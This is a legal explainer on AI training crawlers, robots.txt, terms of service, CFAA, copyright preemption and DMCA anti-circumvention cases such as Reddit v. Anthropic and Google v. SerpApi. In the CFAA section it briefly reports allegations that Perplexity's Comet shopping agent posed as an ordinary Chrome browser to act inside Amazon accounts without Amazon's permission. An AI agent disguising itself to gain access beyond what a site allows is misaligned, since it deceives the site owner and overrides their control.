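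Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers it labels "Accountable". *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured requests not to train when the arrangement launched, but Bing did not yet read those requests in robots.txt. Microsoft was aiming to add this in early 2027, when it will also start to honour the four companies' shared signal. Until then, the new setting lets Bingbot in even though Microsoft does not read the request not to train.

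### The crawler that a site cannot afford to block

Lee and Becker write that small sites face a "Faustian bargain" in which they must let a mixed-use crawler collect their pages for AI training or risk not being found. For Google, this was somewhat exaggerated even in July, because site owners could already use Google-Extended to opt out of AI training, though not to keep their pages out of the AI answers in Google's search results.

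Lee and Becker urged companies to use separate crawlers for separate purposes, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, but Cloudflare's compromise gives companies with mixed-use crawlers less reason to split them. Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare stops those two companies' training crawlers before they get the page, while Google receives the page and promises not to train on it. If Google keeps its promise, none of the three trains on that copy, but site owners have to trust Google to keep it.

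A single site also has almost no bargaining power. Blocking Googlebot would lose it many of its readers, and Google would hardly notice one missing site. Cloudflare could act for many sites at once, so Google would have lost part of its index under the July plan. But those sites would have been hurt first, as competitors that stayed open replaced them in search results. That may be why accepting a promise from Google looked better than going through with the plan.

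A regulator can impose terms without publishers having to give up their search traffic. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026, the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of its AI search answers, and out of the training of models used outside search, while still appearing in ordinary results. This would go further than Google-Extended, but Googlebot would remain a single crawler, so publishers would still depend on what Google did with pages after collecting them. Unlike a website or Cloudflare, the CMA can demand evidence from Google and fine it.

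### Who else pays for the blocks

Blocking AI crawlers can hurt the site that does it. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop appeared in data on people's browsing, so it cannot be explained by missing bots alone. That is a substantial loss for a newspaper that depends on advertising, and many crawlers may ignore the block anyway. Young software companies, whose websites exist to attract customers, rarely block crawlers. Mehri and colleagues found that only 18 of 569 start-up sites blocked a training crawler in robots.txt.

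Researchers and archives have more reason to complain, because they lose access to pages in a dispute between site owners and AI companies. In AnswerIndex's count, 17.8% of the popular sites whose files it could read refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, slightly more than refused GPTBot. Owners have good reason to refuse CCBot, since AI developers train on Common Crawl, but refusing it also keeps the pages from linguists and historians who use Common Crawl's archive. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, from most of its site. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its posts from the Wayback Machine.

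The studies of blocking also rely on these archives. Liu and colleagues used Common Crawl to see what robots.txt files contained in earlier years, and both Cui and colleagues and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Wayback Machine. If more sites block archives completely, researchers will find it harder to establish when a publisher first refused training, which could matter in lawsuits and in histories of the web.

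Small search engines face a different difficulty because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. A new search engine needs the company's approval to reach many of the sites it protects. To be approved, Lee and Becker write, an operator must be honest about its bot and not abuse its access. Those conditions are sensible, and the company says it is making the process more open. But Googlebot reaches most sites because their owners need Google, whereas a start-up has to persuade a private company. A student who runs a modest crawler under its real name may be blocked from more sites than a commercial scraper that pretends to be a human reader. Lee and Becker acknowledge that small sources of traffic need privacy and that their system of trust may not suit everyone.

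## Can a website sue over its terms of service or unauthorised access?

Suppose a scraper posing as a human reader gets past every filter and copies the engineer's whole site, including the forum. She did not write the forum posts, so she can't sue over them as a copyright owner. She could argue instead that the scraper broke into her computer, breached a contract, or interfered with her server. American courts have largely rejected the break-in argument for public pages. The main issue in a California case between Reddit and Anthropic is whether the contract argument works against an AI developer.

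### What counts as breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, usually if they can show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Website owners used to argue that breaking a site's terms made a visitor's access unauthorised, which would have let any company create a federal crime by editing its terms of service.

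The Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed searches only for police work, but his login was valid. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to open that database whatever his reason. They compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, they left open whether a written policy can close the gate or only technology can. It is also unclear whether robots.txt could count as a gate. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* calls the file's legal force unsettled and reports finding only 17 American cases that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion.

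The best-known scraping case under the CFAA is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might quit. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and in 2022 it reached the same result. The judges reasoned that anyone may open a public page without authorisation, so LinkedIn had none to withdraw. But the ruling was preliminary, and the judges decided only that hiQ had raised serious enough questions to keep its access while the case continued.

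hiQ eventually lost its dispute with LinkedIn. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping, when it bought advertising and subscriptions. In late 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached the agreement by scraping and by using contractors who viewed profiles through fake accounts, though some of hiQ's defences were still to be tried. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also accepted liability under the CFAA for the fake accounts, which had given it access to pages behind a login.

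The CFAA gives a website a much stronger claim when the data is behind a login, even if the account holder has let the program in. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, which collected Facebook users' data with their permission, had violated the Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon made a similar argument when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win because customers had given permission but Amazon had not. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected accounts, but the Ninth Circuit put the order on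 hold later that month.

The loss requirement can still defeat a claim about pages behind a login. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by having another company enter a password-protected part of Ryanair's website. The jury put the loss at exactly $5,000, but in January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved that much. The jury's reasoning matters to AI developers that buy data from scraping firms because it suggests that a company may be liable if it hires someone else to get past a login.

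### When has a visitor agreed to the terms?

People who click "I agree" to open an account are usually bound by the terms, whether or not they read them. Many websites instead post their terms behind a link at the bottom of each page, an arrangement that lawyers call browsewrap. Courts then ask whether the visitor knew about the terms, or should have known, and did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms behind such a link, even though the link was close to the buttons he had clicked.

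A crawler that never logs in doesn't click to accept a site's terms, so its operator may not have agreed to them. But the operator may still know the terms well, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?*, suggests that courts may be less forgiving of a sophisticated AI company with actual notice than of a consumer. An older case, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), supports this. Verio's software queried a database of website owners every day, and each answer came with conditions on its use. The federal appeals court in New York held that Verio had accepted the conditions because it knew about them and kept querying the database.

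The engineer could therefore strengthen her position by sending her terms to each crawler's operator and keeping a copy of the letter. That would help against OpenAI or Anthropic, but not against the disguised scraper, because she doesn't know who runs it.

A company that has accepted a website's terms may still be free to scrape its public pages while logged out. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli firm that collects web data for customers. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted Meta's terms. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had also handled hiQ's case, ruled that those terms governed what people did as users of the services and did not prohibit logged-out scraping of public pages. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that the ban on scraping still bound Bright Data after it closed its accounts.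 Meta dropped the rest of the case the next month.

*Meta v. Bright Data* was decided on the wording of Meta's terms, so other platforms could write theirs more broadly. Reddit's user agreement, for example, applies to every visitor, human or bot. But broader wording only helps if the visitor agreed to it. The more people a site claims to bind without asking them to click to accept, the more its terms resemble a copyright, which applies to people whether or not they agreed to it.

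### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, which federal law sometimes displaces, or "preempts". Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

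The engineer's forum shows where the line might fall. If her terms say only "do not copy posts", a suit to enforce them looks much like a copyright suit by someone who doesn't own the copyright. A limit of one request per second protects her server, and a rule that anyone who keeps a copy of a post must delete it when its author does protects her users' privacy.

A state claim can also fail through conflict preemption, which applies when enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of a federal statute. Judge William Alsup relied on this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in May 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

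1. X's users own the copyright in their posts. X has only a non-exclusive licence, which does not let it sue others for copying them.
2. X's terms prohibited scraping without its permission, and X sold access to the posts. If courts enforced the terms against scrapers, X would decide who could copy the posts and collect the money.
3. That would override users who were happy for others to copy their posts. It would also let X forbid copying that copyright law allows, including fair use, and control facts and short phrases that nobody can own.
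4. X would thus have a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had created, so state law could not enforce the ban.

Alsup also thought it was inconsistent for X to disclaim responsibility for its users' posts, which protects it from many lawsuits, while seeking an owner's power to keep others from copying them. He dismissed the case but later let X pursue amended claims that scraping had impaired its servers.

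His ruling does not bind other judges, and courts disagree about how far copyright limits contracts. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable telephone directory. It reasoned that a copyright applies against everyone, while a contract binds only its parties. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) cites that case and claims the support of nearly every federal appeals court with a published opinion on the question.

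In 2022 the appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a song lyrics website, in an unpublished order that does not bind later courts. Genius had alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics to spell out a message in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. But songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics, and the court held that Genius's contract claim was really a claim about copying. Other sites that host writing they don't own face the same obstacle to a contract claim.

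The argument in *ProCD* is also weaker when terms bind more people. A licence in a software box binds whoever buys the box, but terms that bind every visitor to a public website come close to a right against the world. A website owner could win the preemption argument by saying that the terms bind only visitors who agreed to them, but then they wouldn't bind a developer that finds the same posts in Common Crawl, or most others who hold the text.

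### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025 and left copyright out of its complaint. According to Reddit's motion, Anthropic researchers wrote in 2021 that Reddit comments were useful for teaching a model which answers people prefer, and listed more than fifty Reddit communities with especially good data. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's crawling block list since mid-May. Reddit says its logs recorded more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months. Anthropic disagreed with the claims and told Fortune (2025) that it would defend itself "vigorously".

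Reddit sells access to its posts, and in its motion it names Google and OpenAI as licensees. Licensees must connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted its user agreement on every visit, and that Anthropic prevented it from keeping its promises to users.

Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. The company wrote that "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Reddit's statement that it claims no copyright in the posts helps this argument somewhat. The category matters because fair use, a central defence in the AI copyright cases, applies to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

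Mediation failed that August. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court, finding that none of Reddit's five claims was equivalent to copyright. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) sets out her reasons for each:

| Claim | What Reddit alleges | What the judge found beyond copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic's bots scraped for profit despite the user agreement | Limits on methods of access and on conduct that strains Reddit's systems |
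| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic took for free what competitors pay for | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's belongings) | The bots used up server capacity | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic kept Reddit from honouring its privacy promises | Users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic claimed to obey robots.txt but ignored it | False statements, as well as the trespass and interference |

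The order's statement that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound" by the user agreement is not a finding on the merits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that such statements rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". He also agreed with the judge that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping, though this concerns the agreement's terms, not whether Anthropic accepted them.

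The judge also had to resolve any doubt in favour of the state court, so she did not need to be sure that Reddit was right about preemption. Reddit had stressed in its motion that only "complete" preemption, which is rare, can move a case to federal court, while ordinary preemption is a defence that any court can hear. It argued that *X Corp. v. Bright Data* was irrelevant for that reason. Anthropic could therefore still argue preemption in state court.

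Anthropic asked Judge Harold Kahn to dismiss Reddit's claims at a hearing on 12 August 2026. The two sides argued for nearly two hours about whether copyright law preempts the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) wrote in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule.

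The privacy argument is probably Reddit's best answer to preemption, because copyright law does not require anyone to delete a post when its author does. But Reddit sells the same posts to Anthropic's competitors, so a judge may suspect that the dispute is mostly about the unpaid fee. For its contract claim, Reddit also has to show that a bot's visit counts as agreement to its terms.

In March, Judge Thompson found that unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against Anthropic were not equivalent to copyright. But *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in New York had dismissed Reddit's claims of the same two kinds against Perplexity and SerpApi as preempted. The judge allowed claims that the companies had evaded technical protections.

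### Suing over server load

A website owner who sues for trespass does not have to show that the scraper agreed to a contract, because her complaint is about the use of her machines. Anthropic accepted that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's trespass claim against it. The owner must still prove harm, which is difficult.

In 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction search site, to stop crawling eBay. Its crawler was making up to about 100,000 requests a day, no more than 2% of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried that others would do the same and overload the site. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court held that a trespass claim over electronic messages requires actual damage to a computer or interference with how it works. X's original trespass claim against Bright Data failed because X had not convincingly described any such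 harm.

Reddit says it pays its content delivery networks by the volume of data they send, so every bot request costs it money, and that large-scale scraping can slow the site for human readers. But the 100,000 visits in its complaint were spread over months. Bidder's Edge could make about as many in a day, and Reddit has more than 100 million daily users. Unless Reddit can show much heavier traffic from Anthropic, the extra cost looks small. A small site would have a better case, since a single crawler that sends requests too fast could knock the engineer's server offline, but she would still have to find out who sent it.

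Fifty companies that each send a modest number of requests may together slow a site badly without any one of them causing enough harm to be liable. The judge in the eBay case tried to deal with this by considering what would happen if others copied Bidder's Edge, but the later focus on actual harm makes that reasoning harder to rely on.

### A different starting point in Europe

The European Union has no general rule like section 301. Its copyright laws instead make particular contract terms unenforceable, and the EU's highest court held in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that this protection has a gap. PR Aviation, a Dutch price comparison company, collected flight details from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited extracting data automatically for commercial purposes.

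The EU's Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that no contract can take away. PR Aviation argued that these rights allowed it to copy Ryanair's flight details. The court held that these rights apply only to databases that the directive protects. If Ryanair's data had no such protection, the directive did not limit the terms Ryanair could set, and whether those terms were enforceable would depend on national contract law.

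Oddly, an owner can have more freedom to restrict a database that the law doesn't protect than one that it does. This is almost the reverse of *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, where the lack of a copyright counted against the platform. But PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept the terms, so the judgment did not decide whether a crawler accepts terms that a website merely posts. A European contract, like an American one, generally binds only those who agreed to it.

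### What a winning plaintiff gets

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the plaintiff where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Reddit claims lost licensing revenue and higher server costs. A court could estimate the lost revenue from Reddit's existing deals, including one with Google. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* puts Google's reported payment at $60 million a year. The engineer has never sold a licence and would struggle to prove that she lost more than a few dollars. Such a claim is therefore worth most to large platforms that already sell their data.

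A court can also order a defendant to stop scraping. The order protects future posts from that company's crawlers, but it does not remove past posts from a trained model. Nor does it stop the company from getting copies elsewhere, unless it covers those too.

The Decoder reports that Reddit has also asked the court to make Anthropic delete every model and dataset containing Reddit content and to bar it from selling Claude. Such orders have precedents, mostly in settlements with small companies. hiQ, which had little business left by then, agreed to destroy its scraped data and the software it had built from that data. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed, in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos.

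Deleting Claude would be a far larger step, because Anthropic would have to train a replacement without Reddit's posts. A judge would first weigh the harm to Anthropic and its customers against Reddit's loss, which Reddit has already put a price on in its deals with other companies. A payment or a licence is much more likely. Under a licence, Anthropic could keep training on Reddit's posts as long as it removed the ones that users had deleted.

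## Is it illegal to get past a barrier against bots?

A scraper that never agreed to a site's terms can still break American law by getting past a technical barrier. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind, and section 1201 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Publishers and platforms now bring section 1201 claims against AI companies and the scrapers that supply them. A federal judge has ruled that robots.txt is not such a lock. Two other federal judges considered the same anti-bot system eleven days apart in July 2026 and reached different results.

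### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201(a)(1) sets the basic rule that nobody may circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the Act, a measure does this if it normally "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before someone can reach the work. It must also operate with the copyright owner's authority. A login page that requires a password is a simple example. Circumventing includes decrypting a work and avoiding or bypassing the measure without the owner's permission.

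Section 1201(a)(2) separately forbids making or providing tools and services for getting past access controls, which matters for AI because many developers get data from specialist scraping firms. Section 1201(b) forbids tools that defeat copy controls, measures that let people see a work but limit what they can do with it. However, Congress did not forbid getting past a copy control. The chipmaker Nvidia relies on the absence of such a ban in a lawsuit over YouTube videos it allegedly used for AI training. Nvidia argues that a ban would have impeded lawful copying, according to MLex's *Nvidia moves to dismiss US claims over scraping of YouTube* (2026).

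### Why plaintiffs like this claim

A developer accused of copyright infringement will usually argue that training is fair use. Section 1201 covers how the developer got the text, so a developer could win on fair use and still owe damages for bypassing the barrier.

Courts disagree about whether fair use matters in circumvention cases. The Act preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York refused to let a magazine publisher rely on fair use after he had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. In 2004 another appeals court required the plaintiff in a case about garage door openers to show some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010, in a dispute between the maker of World of Warcraft and a company whose bot played the game for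 its customers. In *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025), record companies suing an AI music service argue that a defendant's purpose in circumventing is irrelevant.

The damages available under section 1201 also make it attractive to plaintiffs. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of what the plaintiff lost. In an infringement case, a court awards damages without proof of loss for each work, however often the defendant copied it, and usually only if the owner registered the work before the copying began. Few people register their web pages. Section 1201 also allows "any person injured" to sue, and that may include a platform that owns little of what it publishes.

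If a scraper defeated the engineer's bot test 1,000 times and a court counted each time separately, she could claim at least $200,000, while her contract claim might be worth a few dollars. For a large platform, the total soon becomes absurd. PPC Land's *SerpApi files motion to dismiss Google's DMCA scraping lawsuit* reports that SerpApi, a scraping company that Google sued, calculated that it would owe Google at least $7.06 trillion. At the minimum of $200 per act, that is about 35 billion acts. SerpApi argued that Congress could not have meant the law to work this way.

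### Ziff Davis and the sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and websites, including CNET, IGN and Mashable, and keeps most of its articles outside paywalls. It sued OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot had copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the bot. It claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had circumvented an access control. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, describes the decision as the first in AI copyright litigation on whether ignoring robots.txt counts as circumvention.

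Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim on 15 December 2025. In his *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), he wrote that robots.txt controls access to a page no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the file's request and read the page without a password or any other step. He also held that ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires disabling the measure, such as by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. Three days later he refused to let the publisher amend the claim, the Technology & Marketing Law Blog reports. This dispute did not involve the publisher's main infringement claims.

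Stein had to assume Ziff Davis's account was true, so the ruling is not evidence that GPTBot ignored the files. The ruling also leaves open the possibility that a robots.txt file counts as an access control when software enforces it. In 2007 a Pennsylvania court had treated such a file as an access control because the Wayback Machine's software read it and refused to show visitors the archived pages. Stein distinguished that case on those facts. A site whose server blocks the crawlers listed in its robots.txt file would therefore have a better argument than Ziff Davis had.

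The decision covers only section 1201, but the Technology & Marketing Law Blog predicts that scrapers will cite it in disputes over other laws too. If robots.txt is only a sign, it is harder to argue that it is a closed "gate" under the computer-hacking law.

### Google's search results

SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, runs automated searches on Google and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a small piece of code to run. An ordinary browser passes this test without its user noticing, but most bots fail. Google alleged that SerpApi made its searches look human and, after passing the test once, shared the resulting pass with machines that had never taken the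 test.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons for her decision. Google had described its results as public information that "often" comes with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that may contain copyrighted material such as a photograph. Where a results page contains nothing copyrighted, SearchGuard cannot control access to a copyrighted work, so she dismissed that part of the case for good.

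Her other reason concerned the pages that do contain a copyrighted photograph. Google had to show that SearchGuard protected the photograph with its owner's authority. Google said it had licences to display such images but did not describe their terms, and a licence to display a picture does not necessarily include permission to restrict access to it. She let Google try again on this part.

Google did better on the technical questions. The judge accepted that SerpApi's alleged methods could be circumvention, that Google could sue without owning the copyrights, and that offering a circumvention service is enough, even without a sale. According to Search Engine Journal, she also thought a barrier does not have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material.

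In August Google filed an amended complaint that claimed authority from four sources: its licence from Reddit, deals with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. The judge found all four inadequate on 9 November. She gave Google until 30 November to amend again, after which the dismissal would become final. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

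### Reddit's posts in the same results

Reddit had already sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York in October 2025. It alleged that SerpApi got past SearchGuard to collect excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results, and that Perplexity used them to answer its users' questions. Reddit (2025) also alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. The dispute is about retrieval, but a scraper gets past a barrier the same way whether the text is used for answers or for training.

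On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* summarises his reasoning. He thought at least some excerpts were long and original enough for copyright to protect. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any person can open. The judge compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock on a door, which still controls access even though it opens for residents.

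Reddit (2026) had argued in its brief that a barrier can have copyright holders' authority even if they did not design, install or operate it. The judge agreed that they need not approve SearchGuard specifically, so long as they have broadly authorised measures to control access. He found that authority in users' agreement to give Reddit rights in their posts and in Reddit's contract with Google, which restricted how Google could use the posts and required protection against unauthorised access.

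He also held that Perplexity could be liable for its own actions, not just as a customer, because it allegedly configured and ran the searches using SerpApi's tool. SerpApi (2026) had objected that Reddit's claims had no link to copyright infringement. The judge did not decide whether the law requires such a link, because he thought Reddit had shown one anyway. He dismissed the claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard does not limit what people do with search results once they have them.

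### Why the results differed

The two judges largely agreed on how SearchGuard works and what SerpApi had allegedly done to it, but they were looking at different text and different agreements.

| | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Text or images at issue | Search results in general, some with licensed images | Excerpts of Reddit posts |
| Copyright | None in bare links and facts; other companies own the images | Users own most posts; Reddit owns tens of thousands of its own |
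| Authority for the barrier | No licence terms in the first complaint; four inadequate sources in the second | Reddit's user agreement and specific terms in its contract with Google |
| Circumvention | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Outcome | Dismissed twice, partly for good | Main DMCA claims proceed |

In July, Judge Engelmayer attributed the contrast to how little Google had said about its licences, Loeb & Loeb note. That explanation became less complete in November, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered Google's licence from Reddit and still did not find that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. The reason may again be a lack of detail, as SerpApi (2026) had complained in its second motion that Google neither disclosed nor quoted the agreement. But she may also require more specific permission than Judge Engelmayer does. Neither judge's ruling binds the other,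 so the same contract could support a claim in New York but not in California.

Both judges also ruled before any trial. Reddit still has to prove what SerpApi and Perplexity did, and that the agreements gave Google the authority Reddit claims.

### Access or copying?

Several AI companies offer a different defence, arguing that the barrier they got past was only a copy control. YouTube lets anyone watch most videos but uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes the files harder to download. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, defendants argue that a video anyone can watch has no access control, while plaintiffs answer that one measure can control both access and copying.

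In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed record companies to add a section 1201 claim about the cipher to their suit against the AI music company Suno. Suno had raised this defence, according to *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (Saylor, 2026). Nvidia had a more sympathetic hearing in California in July. *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge pressed a group of video makers on whether their complaint about bypassing YouTube's protections was really about copyright.

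The distinction also matters for text. A script that disables copying and pasting leaves the article visible, so a court might well call it a copy control. A bot test that visitors must pass before the server sends the article looks much more like an access control.

### Who gets the benefit

The engineer has a good claim if she puts a real bot test in front of the repair guides she wrote, because she owns the copyright and authorised the barrier. For the forum, she would need terms in which members allow her and the companies working with her to restrict automated access to their posts. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* similarly advises businesses to write down who may use their data, on what conditions, and who may protect it. She has no claim under section 1201 if she only adds a line to robots.txt.

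A block that checks only a visitor's name, which a scraper can falsify, falls between the two. SerpApi allegedly used false browser names, but SearchGuard also tested the browser, so the two rulings don't settle whether giving a false name is circumvention by itself.

The engineer's barrier also protects the guides only on her own site. She probably wants Googlebot to index them, and then excerpts appear in Google's results, where only SearchGuard protects them from scrapers. Reddit could cite a contract it negotiated with Google about protecting its posts, but the engineer has no such contract, and Google has little reason to offer her one.

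Section 1201 also does not restrict the use of text once someone has got it past a barrier. A developer can download a repost, or an old copy from Common Crawl, without circumventing anything. The ruling against Perplexity may not help plaintiffs much in such cases, because Perplexity allegedly ran the searches itself. A developer that bought a dataset would have a stronger defence.

### A piracy law for public facts?

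Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, sees these lawsuits as part of a wider effort to charge for access to the open web. AI companies are the main targets, but other people lose access too. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit. Search Engine Journal warns that if courts accept Google's theory, any platform displaying licensed material could use the DMCA to keep bots away from pages that everyone can see. This would also keep bots from collecting the facts on those pages, which copyright does not protect.

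The platforms reply that letting people read a page does not mean letting a company harvest it. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), says SerpApi overrides the choices of websites and rights holders about who gets access. A Reddit spokesperson, in a statement PYMNTS reproduces, said such scrapers "are turning the openness of the Internet against itself". Judge Engelmayer was receptive to this argument. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) quotes his view that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace that Congress wanted to promote.

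This reply is more convincing from Reddit than from Google. Reddit's posts are people's own writing, sometimes about their health or addictions, and users who delete a post from Reddit can't delete a scraper's copy. Google built its index by copying other people's pages. Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge told Ars Technica, in remarks that Novaknown quotes, that Google has talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To win, Google has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which invites questions about its own use of that work.

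Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling protects access to search results that contain only links and facts. It offers less protection for access to ordinary web pages, because almost all of them contain some original writing or a photograph. A researcher who wants only the prices from a shop's website may therefore face the same ban on bypassing its barrier as someone copying the whole site. Congress anticipated part of this problem and let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. Since 2021 university researchers have had an exemption for text and data mining, but it covers films and electronic texts that their institution owns or has licensed indefinitely, and few web pages meet that condition.

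## Can copyright owners in the United States refuse training?

American copyright owners can tell AI developers not to train on their work, but nothing in the Copyright Act gives that refusal legal effect. Anyone who copies a work normally needs the owner's permission. The main exception is fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. A developer may therefore ignore an owner's refusal if training is fair use, but otherwise needs permission even from an owner who never refused. Under European law, by contrast, an owner's opt-out does have legal effect.

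*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) concerned a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" that the rap group 2 Live Crew released after the music publisher refused permission. The Supreme Court wrote that if a use is fair, "no permission need be sought or granted", so the refusal did not count against the group.

### How judges decide what is fair

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

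1. The purpose of the copying. It is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original, and less likely if it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a repair manual.
3. How much of the work was copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including markets that its owner might reasonably enter later.

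Judges have no formula for combining the factors, but purpose and market effect usually matter most. For example, a developer training on the engineer's guide to water pumps would copy all of it, which favors the engineer, but the guide is factual, which favors the developer. A judge would then ask whether training a model is a different purpose from teaching people to mend pumps, and whether the model damages any market that belongs to the engineer.

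### Bought books and pirated books

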